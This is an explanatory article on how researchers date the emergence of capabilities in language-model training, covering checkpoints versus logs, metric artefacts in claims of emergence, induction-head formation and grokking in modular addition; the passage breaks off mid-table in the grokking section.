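# Watching Capabilities Emerge Within a Training Run and Comparing Checkpoints

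## Training runs, checkpoints and the first appearance of a capability

A neural network such as a large language model starts with random settings and acquires its abilities during training, which can take weeks. Researchers often want to know when a particular ability first appeared, such as copying text accurately, solving arithmetic problems or correcting its own mistakes. They can record the training closely while it runs, or save copies of the model along the way and test and compare them later. The two methods can give different dates for the same change, and a change that looks sudden in a handful of saved copies may look gradual in a closer record.

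### What happens during training

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights (or parameters), the adjustable numbers inside the network. Loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so a probability of 0.90 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Reported losses are usually averages over many tokens.

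*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on saving progress in large training jobs, describes the short cycle that training repeats. A program takes a batch of text, computes the model's loss on it, and calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that loss. An algorithm called the optimiser then uses the result to update the weights. Each cycle is called a step. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each batch for the 32-billion-parameter version held 1,024 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 8.4 million tokens. The main phase of training covered 5.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 656,000 steps. It took about 44 days, so the weights changed about every six seconds.

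A training run's initial weights and the order of its training text are random, and a number called the seed fixes both. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained the same models repeatedly, changing only the seed. The resulting models were similar in most respects but not identical.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning normally starts from a pretrained model. Ettinger and colleagues trained one variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model, and another, Olmo 3 Think, only after further training on worked examples and preferred answers. Both variants had already learned from earlier training when reinforcement learning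 began, so an ability that appears early in reinforcement learning may have been learned earlier.

### Logs and checkpoints

A log is a record of measurements or outputs that a program writes during the run. Logs take little storage. One four-byte loss value for each of Olmo 3's 656,000 steps fills 2.6 megabytes. However, somebody has to decide beforehand what to measure. The published curves for Olmo 3 show the loss and the overall size of the proposed weight changes throughout pretraining, but nobody can work out from them whether the model could add four-digit numbers at step 40,000. Logs of the model's own writing, which reinforcement learning produces in quantity, are a partial exception, because people can search them later for things they had not thought of during the run.

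A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one step of training. Anyone who has it can run the model as it was at that step and ask it new questions, even years later. *Olmo 3 1125 32B*, the Allen Institute for AI's documentation page for the pretrained model, gives the single line of code that loads the checkpoint from step 10,000.

Storage sets the limit. Large models usually keep their working weights as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. The optimiser needs far more. The common type, Adam, keeps a more precise copy of every weight and two running averages of past updates, and each of these takes four bytes. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on saving memory in large training jobs, sets out this sum of 12 bytes per parameter, and Han and colleagues add the two bytes for the working weights to reach 14. For a model with 32 billion parameters and a run of 656,000 steps, simple multiplication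 gives the following:

| What is in the copy | Bytes per parameter | One copy | A copy every 1,000 steps | A copy every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 2 | 64 GB | 42 TB | 42,000 TB |
| Weights and optimiser state | 14 | 448 GB | 294 TB | 294,000 TB |

The published sizes for BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, fit the rule. BigScience, the collaboration that trained it, lists 329 GB for the weights alone and 2.3 TB for the full checkpoint, which is again about seven times as large.

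Testing a capability requires only the weights. The optimiser state matters for restarting the run, because without it the first updates can be erratic, as *LLMTailor* (2026) explains. A full checkpoint also holds the position in the training data and the learning-rate schedule, according to *FastPersist* (2024). Although it takes more storage, a full checkpoint helps to date a change, because a researcher who finds something interesting between two checkpoints can resume training from the earlier one and examine that interval more closely.

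Most checkpoints exist because hardware breaks. Han and colleagues cite a 54-day period of training for Meta's Llama 3 in which unexpected failures caused 419 of 466 interruptions. Engineers decide how often to save based on how much work they are willing to lose, and they have little use for a copy once it has served its purpose. The system that Han and colleagues built saves small differences very often, but it holds them in temporary memory and deletes them once a full copy is safe on disk, so no fine-grained history is left to study. Accidents also leave gaps in the record. The Allen Institute for AI reports on its page for a later model, *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct*, that a checkpointing problem left only the final few checkpoints of the run fit for release.

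### Three comparisons behind one word

When one saved model fails a test and another passes it, what the difference means depends on how the two models are related. They may be successive checkpoints of one run, models from two runs that differ only in their seed, or finished models of different sizes, each trained separately from scratch. Writers have used the word "emergence" for all three cases, which has caused a good deal of confusion.

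The best-known definition of emergence concerns model size. Wei and colleagues (2022) defined emergent abilities as those that smaller models lack and larger models have, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted them. This definition does not address how quickly a model acquires an ability during training. If a model with one billion parameters fails at arithmetic and one with ten billion succeeds, the larger model may have acquired the skill within a hundred steps or over a hundred thousand.

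*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "emergence" for an event within a single training run. It defines the "point of emergence" as the first step at which the model's most likely next token is the correct one. This is the relevant sense for anyone who wants to determine when a capability first appeared.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on synthetic tasks, using different random seeds. At many sizes, the runs fell into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and the share of runs in each group changed gradually with size. On a counting task, the curve of performance against size jumped for one seed and rose almost in a straight line for another, although the data and settings were the same. Laboratories normally train only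 one model at each size because of the cost, so they could end up with either curve. Using the same seed number throughout does not help because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a given seed produces unrelated initial weights in models of different sizes.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, define emergence by pretraining loss instead of model size. They call an ability emergent if it is absent from models with a higher loss and present in models with a lower one. On their twelve test sets, models of different sizes scored about the same when their losses were equal, which let them place checkpoints from one run and finished models from many runs on a single scale. Loss is less useful for dating when an ability appears, because it falls slowly later in a run, and a narrow band of loss can then cover a very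 long stretch of training.

Comparing successive checkpoints is the only way to show when a particular model acquired a capability. The checkpoints come from the same run and seed, so differences between them cannot be due to one having a luckier start. For the same reason, a single run cannot show whether the capability appeared at a typical point in training.

### Onset and what checkpoints can say about it

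To date a capability, researchers need a score, s(t), at training step t and a criterion, c, the score that counts as having the capability. The onset is the smallest t at which s(t) is at least c. The sustained onset is the smallest t from which the score stays at or above c, either to the end of the run or for a period stated in advance. The two are the same only if the score does not fall below c during that time after the onset.

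They came apart in an experiment with Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI released with 154 checkpoints per run. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports accuracy on a test of logical deduction in which the model must put several items in order. In the model with 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy was 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end, step 143,000. In the model with 410 million parameters it peaked at 28% at step 100,000 and then fell to 4%. With a criterion of 20%, the smaller model has an onset and no sustained onset. Anyone who tested only its final checkpoint would conclude that it had never had the ability at all. (OLMo 3 shows losses between neighbouring checkpoints as well.)

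The figures for the larger model also show how imprecisely a few checkpoints can date the onset of an ability. On the same criterion, they place it after step 10,000 and no later than step 50,000, a gap of about 84 billion tokens. The paper states that an internal signal in this model preceded the ability by roughly 49,000 steps. That figure appears to be counted from step 1,000, by which time the signal had ended, to step 50,000. If the ability appeared soon after step 10,000, the lead was only about 9,000 steps. The signal would still have come first, but establishing how much warning it gives would require observations between steps 10,000 and 50,000.

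In general, checkpoints place the onset of a capability between the last failure and the first success. This assumes that the capability did not appear and vanish again between two earlier checkpoints that both failed the test. Baherwani and colleagues explicitly assume that once a model gets their test item right, it will not later revert to a wrong answer, and they report that this held in their data. They can therefore test the middle checkpoint, discard half the run, and repeat, which takes about eight tests instead of 154. They then give the onset as the midpoint between the last failing checkpoint and the first successful one. For most of a Pythia run, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the midpoint is off by at most 500 steps, or about a billion tokens. If a capability comes and goes, the same search could settle on any one of several onsets without revealing the others.

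A checkpoint every 1,000 steps is dense enough to follow logical deduction in the larger Pythia model, which improved over tens of thousands of steps, but not to follow copying. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) measured how much better Pythia models predict a random sequence the second time it appears, in nats, the unit of loss when it uses natural logarithms. The advantage was only 0.022 nats at step 512, after 1.07 billion tokens. At the next checkpoint, step 1,000, after about 2.1 billion tokens, it was 9.7 nats, which means that the typical probability of the right token was about 16,000 times higher on the repeat. The change took at most 488 steps, and there are no public observations from between the two checkpoints.

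The useful measure is therefore the number of checkpoints that fall within the change. Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart will catch a change that takes 5,000 steps about five times, but they will most likely miss one that takes 200 and show only the model before and after it. Since researchers don't know the speed in advance, they tend to sample more heavily where they expect change. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), a study of how internal representations of character traits form, took most of its 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from the early part of the run. This was possible because that model's checkpoints are about 4 billion tokens apart. Those of Apertus, another open model in the study, are about 210 billion tokens apart, so a change as early as Pythia's copying would be finished long before the first checkpoint after the start.

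### When the metric makes the jump

Widely spaced checkpoints can make a gradual change look abrupt, and so can the way a test is scored. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) made the argument about scoring in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which challenged claims about emergence across model sizes.

Their argument starts from the observation that loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. If so, the probability p of getting any single token right rises smoothly too. But many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If the answer has K tokens and each is correct independently of the others, the chance of getting them all right is p^K.

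If an answer has 20 tokens that must all be right, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 gets about 1% of answers right. It gets 12% right at 0.90 and 82% at 0.99, so a modest improvement in per-token accuracy turns a poor score into a good one. The same gain also raises the score more when accuracy is already high. A rise from 0.90 to 0.91 adds three percentage points, and a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 adds fifteen. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the assumption of independence is false. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lift the share of perfect answers above p^K, but the team found that the simple formula reproduced the general shape of the published curves.

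Using too few test questions can make a capability seem to appear even more suddenly. A model whose true score is 1.2% will get every question wrong on a 50-question test more than half the time. It then appears to have no ability, and the next larger model seems to have gained it all at once.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models of the GPT-3 family, using multiplication and addition problems. When they kept the models' answers but replaced all-or-nothing accuracy with a count of how many tokens would need correcting, the jump became a steady improvement. When they added test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of about 220 tasks, they found that at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed emergence. They also produced the effect deliberately in small networks that compress and rebuild images. These networks improved smoothly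 with size, but when the researchers counted only images rebuilt to within a fixed error, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

The experiments compared finished models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints because per-token accuracy also rises during a run. Anyone who dates a capability by exact-match accuracy may only be recording when the test began to detect a skill that had been growing steadily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, sensibly recommends scoring the same outputs on a continuous scale, varying the prompts and difficulty, and looking for internal measures that change before the headline score.

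### Jumps that survive a continuous metric

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that the reported cases of emergent abilities in language models were probably artefacts, not that models cannot have such abilities. The later literature mostly accepts this for some cases and rejects it for others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, takes the same view and notes that sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures within single runs. However, the evidence varies in quality, and some of it shows less than it first seems to.

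Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects, all three models were no more accurate than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then they began to improve. The probability they gave to the correct option followed the same pattern. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, improved earlier, but before the threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of one quarter. This is good evidence that progress on some tests has a starting point that remains when the metric changes. It is weaker evidence that the progress is sudden, since scores rose gradually after that point.

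Zhao and colleagues applied the same test to their own finding. They took a small pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scrambled its last attention layer and its output layer in 80 different ways, and trained each version further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some versions ended near 0% accuracy because they never learned to answer in the required format, while the others reached at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The split remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy, so the choice of metric did not create it. But they compared finished models across seeds, so the result does not show how quickly any one model learned the format.

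Baherwani and colleagues have more direct evidence of change within a run. They tracked the probability that Pythia models gave to one correct token, and it stayed very low, then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. Because they measured a single token, the jump can't come from the p^K effect of requiring several tokens to be correct. It could still come from the metric, though, because probability is an exponential function of loss. If the loss on that token falls steadily from 10 to 0, the probability is still only 5% when the loss reaches 3, and nearly all of the rise comes after that. This objection doesn't apply to the copying score, which also jumped but is measured in units of loss.

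Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns, which govern how much the model draws on each earlier token, from the first successful checkpoint into the last failing one. Doing this for a small set of components restored most of the missing performance. The two checkpoints therefore differed in a specific mechanism, not just in which side of a threshold they fell on.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, describes work by Sun and Wang, who examined twelve benchmarks and found that none showed the abrupt transition that "emergence" usually implies. They also complain that most of the evidence for emergence comes from a few prominent models.

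A continuous metric removes jumps caused by the scoring method, but not those caused by the spacing between checkpoints. The copying score rose from 0.022 to 9.7 nats between two checkpoints 488 steps apart, and it may have risen within twenty steps or evenly across the whole interval. Finding out requires measuring the score during the run, or restarting from the earlier checkpoint and saving more often.

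## How induction heads appear early in training

The jump in copying between steps 512 and 1,000 of the Pythia runs is part of the most closely studied change in language-model training. Early in pretraining, a model develops a small mechanism, whose main component is called an induction head, that can continue any sequence that has already occurred in its input. The induction head appears at about the same time as the model becomes broadly better at using context, and since 2022 researchers have been studying how much of that improvement the heads cause.

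### How two attention heads continue a sequence

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of stacked layers. A transformer holds a long list of numbers for every token in the text, and each layer adds to the numbers in these lists. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The Pythia model with one billion parameters has 16 layers with eight heads each, for a total of 128.

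A head computes a query, a key and a value from the numbers at each token. To update one token, it compares that token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. It then averages the values using those weights and adds the result to the current token's numbers. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a high weight.

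Suppose a text reads "Vell Tarn met Vell", where each word is one token and both names are invented. "Tarn" is a good guess for what comes next, but the model cannot have learned this from its training data. Two heads in different layers produce the guess:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it. The numbers at "Tarn" now record that "Vell" came just before.
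2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "Vell". The query matches any key that records a preceding "Vell". Only the key at "Tarn" does, so most of the weight goes there.
3. The induction head copies the identity of "Tarn" to the current position, and this raises the probability of "Tarn" as the next token.

Induction heads need two layers because a single head can only compare one token with another, and a token on its own doesn't show which token came before it. An ordinary one-layer model therefore never forms induction heads. The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

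### Thirty-four models and one abrupt change

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads account for most in-context learning in transformers. They used "in-context learning" to mean that models predict tokens better when there is more text before them, which is broader than the common meaning of picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Their in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. It is negative when the later token is easier to predict, but people usually quote its size without the sign. The two positions were arbitrary, and other positions gave similar results.

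To find induction heads, the team showed each model a random sequence of tokens twice. During the repeat, they measured each head's prefix-matching score, which is how much attention weight it gave to the token that had followed the current one the first time. Because the tokens were random, the model could not rely on familiar phrases. To count as an induction head, a head also had to raise the probability of the token it attended to.

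The study covered 34 models, each trained once. The small models had one to six layers and trained for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens. The team saved a checkpoint of each every 50 steps, or 200 per model. The full-scale models had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. The team had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each of these, taken at steps that doubled each time (32, 64, 128 and so on).

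All the models with more than one layer went through the same change. Their in-context learning score grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same stretch of training. The loss curve, which otherwise flattened steadily, had a bump where the loss fell faster than just before or after. According to the paper, this all happened between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is 1 or 2% of the way through training for the large models. For the small models, a later section on their training gives a range of roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens.

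The team also looked at individual tokens in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. During the change, the model became much better at predicting "leys" at the end of "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A mechanism that copies whatever followed the same token last time would produce this error.

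### What two checkpoints would have shown

A researcher might have only two checkpoints of one of the small models, saved after half a billion and ten billion training tokens. The early checkpoint has no induction heads and makes little use of distant context, while the late one has the heads and a higher score. If disabling the heads in the late checkpoint lowered its score, that would be good evidence that the finished model relies on them.

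But they would learn very little about timing, because with only two checkpoints, everything the model learned between them appears to have happened together. They would probably assume that in-context learning had improved gradually, as loss does, which Olsson and colleagues say is what one would naively expect.

Having 200 saved copies made the coincidence in time informative. If two unrelated changes each fell at random into one of the 199 intervals between copies, they would share an interval about once in 199 cases. With 15 copies, they would share one about once in 14. These odds are only a rough guide, because real changes are not spread evenly over training, but they show why the team considered the coincidence weaker evidence in their large models. Four of the six full-scale models have only one saved copy between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, at step 4,096. The small models have about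 40 copies between 1 and 3 billion.

The closely spaced checkpoints also showed that the score was nearly flat, then rose steeply, then became flat again. The score is a difference between two losses, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot have created the jump.

The order of events is harder to establish. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, followed several measures through the training of a 125-million-parameter model. The prefix-matching score and the head's direct effect on the output rose first, and accuracy at completing the repeated sequence rose slightly later. Part of this delay arises because accuracy is scored all-or-nothing. The correct token's average rank among the model's guesses changed at about the same time as the attention measures.

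### From coincidence to cause

Induction heads may form at the same time as in-context learning improves because a third change drives both. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this change might be the model first learning to combine heads in different layers. That would make induction heads possible, along with other, unidentified mechanisms that could be responsible for much of the improvement.

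A scheduled change in the training settings could also drive both. The team looked for one and reports that none matched. In the small models, though, the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, did not reach its full value until 1.5 billion tokens, partway through the change. The rising learning rate does not explain why one-layer models on the same schedule showed no change, but it may have affected the timing.

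The team's strongest evidence came from more than 50,000 ablations, in which they disabled one attention head at a time in every saved copy of the small models. Some of these models had attention heads but no MLPs, the layers that process each token separately. In these attention-only models, nearly all in-context learning depended on induction heads, from the start of the change to the end of training. The results from models with MLPs are harder to interpret, because disabling a head can also disrupt the MLPs that use its output. The team did no ablations on the full-scale models because of the cost.

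| Models | Saved copies per run | Ablations | The team's rating of the evidence that induction heads do most in-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | 200 | Yes | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLPs | 200 | Yes | Medium, causal |
| Full-scale | 14 or 15 | No | Medium, correlational |

Ablating heads only in the finished model can show that it depends on them now, but other components might have produced the original improvement and lost their role later. *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, a 2024 study of a small transformer trained on a synthetic task, found something similar. At the end of training, blocking the direct route from first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. Blocking the same route at earlier checkpoints showed that those heads had once helped reduce the loss.

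A better test is to change when the heads can form and see whether the improvement moves with them. Olsson and colleagues did this with a design they call "smeared keys". In each head, they replaced the key k at position j with a mixture of that key and the one before it:

k′(j) = w·k(j) + (1 − w)·k(j − 1)

The model learns the weight w, which lies between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, the key at "Tarn" would now contain information about "Vell" without a previous-token head, so one layer is enough. One-layer models with smeared keys developed the in-context learning that ordinary ones lacked, and two-layer models developed it earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites this shift in timing as causal evidence that no single checkpoint could provide. The evidence is convincing for small models, but the team trained smeared-key models with only one and two layers, and the new design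 might also help any other mechanism that uses pairs of neighbouring tokens.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, changed the training data instead. They estimated which training examples did most to strengthen induction heads in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, then retrained the models. Leaving out the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Leaving out or repeating the same number of random examples had little effect. In-context learning rose and fell with the heads. Chen, Luo and Pan call this direct causal evidence of a link between the two, which seems slightly too strong. Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive text, such as computer code and LaTeX, the markup used for scientific papers, and such text might also teach a model other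 ways of using context. The experiment shows that the training data affected when the heads formed, but it is less conclusive about whether the heads caused the change in in-context learning.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, a 2025 paper, tried to separate in-context learning from copying. Its training method, HAPAX, leaves out the loss on any token that an induction head could predict, so the model gets little reward for learning to copy. Models trained this way developed fewer and weaker induction heads, without the usual abrupt change. They could still learn from examples in the prompt to do tasks whose answers did not appear there. This undermines the idea that the abrupt change marks the start of in-context learning in general, though it does not prove that such learning can happen without induction heads, since some remained.

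Other work suggests that the two meanings of "in-context learning" involve different mechanisms. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, a 2025 study of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, distinguishes induction heads from function-vector heads, which encode the task that a set of examples illustrates. Aoyama and colleagues cite it as evidence that function-vector heads, rather than induction heads, learn tasks from examples. In the models tracked in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), function-vector heads appeared later than induction heads. The best-supported claim, which is narrower than the original proposal, is therefore that induction heads cause most of the improvement in predicting tokens late in a text in small models.

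### Predicting when the heads form

Aoyama and colleagues trained models from scratch on a billion tokens each and saved 30 checkpoints, most densely at the start. They varied the batch size B, which is the number of sequences in a step, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens in a sequence. They dated the heads to the point where the prefix-matching score began to climb, and found that the number of steps needed was roughly

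574,000 ÷ (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Model size made no significant difference. With 1,024-token sequences, the formula gives about 2,800 steps for a batch of 16 and about 780 for a batch of 512. The larger batch needs fewer steps but far more text, about 407 million tokens compared with 46 million. Which run formed a head "earlier" can therefore depend on whether one counts steps or tokens.

The formula's predictions closely matched the observed onset times (a correlation of 0.986), which varied little across three seeds in the six settings where the team checked. For Pythia, which uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, the formula predicts onset at about step 390. This is plausible because Pythia's copying score jumped soon afterwards. The formula is less accurate for the small models of Olsson and colleagues, which used about a million tokens per step in sequences of 8,192. It predicts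 onset at about 0.4 billion tokens, but the change began at around one billion. Their sequences were longer than any that Aoyama and colleagues tested, and their slowly rising learning rate may have delayed the heads.

The effect of context length on when induction heads form is not yet settled. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time a simplified transformer took to form an induction head on a minimal task grew with the square of the context length. In natural text, Aoyama and colleagues mostly found that the heads formed in fewer training steps when contexts were longer. To explain a similar conflict with another study, they suggest that longer stretches of natural text contain more repeated pairs to learn from and give the model more tokens per step, while extra length in an artificial recall task mainly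 adds distractions.

### Three larger models in 2026

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) looked for induction heads in three models with about a billion active parameters. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model that has seven billion parameters but uses only about a billion for each token. Xu planned to test ten checkpoints of each model, spaced further apart later in training, but tested only eight for OLMoE. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave the correct earlier token at least 50 times as much weight as a typical other token.

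Xu also tracked attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention weight on the first token of a text regardless of content. The table shows the first tested checkpoint at which each model met the criterion.

| Model | Earliest checkpoint tested (tokens) | At least three induction heads | At least half of all heads are sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2 million | 6 billion | 300 billion |
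| OLMo 1B | 2 billion | 23 billion | 264 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion | 20 billion | 419 billion |

Attention sinks became common long after induction heads formed, at 11 times as many training tokens in OLMo and 21 times as many in OLMoE. Xu concludes that these are two separate transitions, and the gaps are wide enough to support this even with few checkpoints.

The dates for the induction heads themselves are much less certain. OLMoE already met the criterion at its first available checkpoint, so 20 billion tokens is only an upper limit. For OLMo at 10 billion tokens, one of Xu's analyses shows two of the three final induction heads, while another implies only one. The main Pythia series has no checkpoint between 1.1 billion and 6.3 billion tokens. However, a separate check in the same paper at step 1,000, about 2.1 billion tokens, found a head that already gave the correct token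 125 times the typical weight. At least one induction head had therefore formed by a third of the token count in the table.

Xu acknowledges that the spacing between checkpoints may have made separate changes look like one. In Pythia, the first sizeable group of sinks appears at the same checkpoint as the induction heads, which Xu treats as a limit of the data rather than evidence of a single transition. Testing the public checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000 for both sinks and induction heads would take little work and would help show whether they emerge together.

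Checkpoint spacing also affects Xu's claim that sinks spread abruptly in OLMo and gradually in OLMoE. In OLMo, their share of all heads rose from 7% to 70% between two tested checkpoints 147 billion tokens apart, about half the length of Pythia's run. That is an average of 0.43 percentage points per billion tokens. In OLMoE, the share rose from 3.5% to 42% between 20 and 104 billion tokens, an average of 0.46 points per billion. OLMo's rise looks sharper mainly because it came later, and a logarithmic scale compresses later intervals.

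The set of induction heads changes considerably during training. Xu compared the induction heads at the first checkpoint that had any with those at the end of training. Of all the heads in either group, only about a third were in both. The two strongest early induction heads in OLMoE had almost completely lost the pattern by the end. In Pythia, disabling the heads that later dropped out reduced accuracy on a copying test by 10 percentage points when they first formed, but made no measurable difference at the end, when they had become attention sinks. One of OLMoE's former induction heads had instead begun attending to earlier copies of the current token. Disabling it still reduced accuracy by about three points, a large share of a final score of only 4 or 5%. Xu compared this drop with the effect of disabling random heads in the same layer.

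The ability to copy can therefore persist while the heads responsible for it change, so researchers need to date the onset of the ability separately from the onset of a particular head. Tracing the final heads backwards through training misses those that dropped out. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* used this method in 3-billion-parameter models. In a model that had gained layers during training, most of the strongest induction heads descended from early ones. This does not contradict Xu, because the method could not have found early heads that later lost the pattern.

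Xu trained each model once, with one seed, and expects that other runs would gain and lose different heads. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) has the same limitation. It followed heads that fetch facts from earlier in a long text through 45 checkpoints of one OLMo 2 run. The number of these heads stayed around 100 until about 2 trillion tokens, then rose to between 300 and 449. As it rose, a measure of how strongly the model's heads used their queries fell. The paper does not claim that either change caused the other, which a single run cannot show.

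## Modular addition and progress hidden behind flat test accuracy

Induction heads formed while the loss was visibly improving, so anyone who measured it often enough could have seen that something was happening. There is no such sign in some small networks trained on arithmetic. In what researchers call grokking, these networks answer all their training examples correctly within about a thousand steps, fail on nearly all unseen examples for many thousands more, and then learn to answer those too.

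In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this delayed generalization in small transformers that filled the gaps in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, the numbers start again from 0 after 96, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The team gave each number to the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 12 comes after 11. In their best-known run, a network trained on half of the division table reached almost perfect accuracy on those examples in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to become almost perfect. The loss on the unseen half rose for most of the first 100,000 steps before it began to fall.

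The delay depends on how much data the network sees. On a harder table, when the network saw between 25% and 30% of the entries, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, accuracy on seen and unseen examples rose more or less together.

### How the network adds

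Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered one such network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network, a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, learned addition modulo 113. Given two numbers a and b from 0 to 112, it had to output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Every step used the whole training set, so each epoch (one pass through the data) was a single step. They trained for 40,000 epochs with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step.

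The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The number a then corresponds to the angle wa, and the network works as follows:

1. The embedding, the layer that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these together to obtain the angle of the sum:
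   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)
4. The output layer adds up these values over several frequencies. The total is the score for c, and the answer with the highest score wins.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, as it always is for the correct answer. With a single frequency, some wrong answers also come very close to 1, so the network combined five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If a is 100 and b is 20, the sum is 120 and the correct answer is 7. The table compares this answer with two wrong ones, weighting all five frequencies equally, although the real network weighted some more heavily than others.

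| Frequency k | c = 7 (correct) | c = 15 | c = 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

At frequency 14 alone, the three answers are almost impossible to tell apart. Together, the five frequencies separate them easily.

Ablations confirmed that the finished network depended on this method. When the team removed the part of the MLP's output that carries the five frequencies, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. When they instead kept only the five frequencies in the network's output, the test loss fell by 70%, which shows that the other frequencies were slightly harmful.

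### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned these ablations into two progress measures, quantities that change fairly smoothly before the test score jumps. To compute either measure, they first ran a checkpoint of the network on all 12,769 pairs, which gave a 113-by-113 grid of scores for each possible answer. They then used a Fourier transform to rewrite each grid as a sum of waves in a and b.

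To calculate restricted loss, the team set everything to zero except the constant term and the waves that make up cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the five frequencies. They then converted the result back into scores and computed the loss. This is the loss the network would have if it used only the trigonometric method.

For excluded loss, they instead deleted only the waves at the five frequencies and measured the loss on the training examples. Memorised answers are spread thinly over many waves, so deleting a few makes little difference to a network that relies on memory. Excluded loss rises as the network comes to rely on the trigonometric method.

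The two measures divided the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
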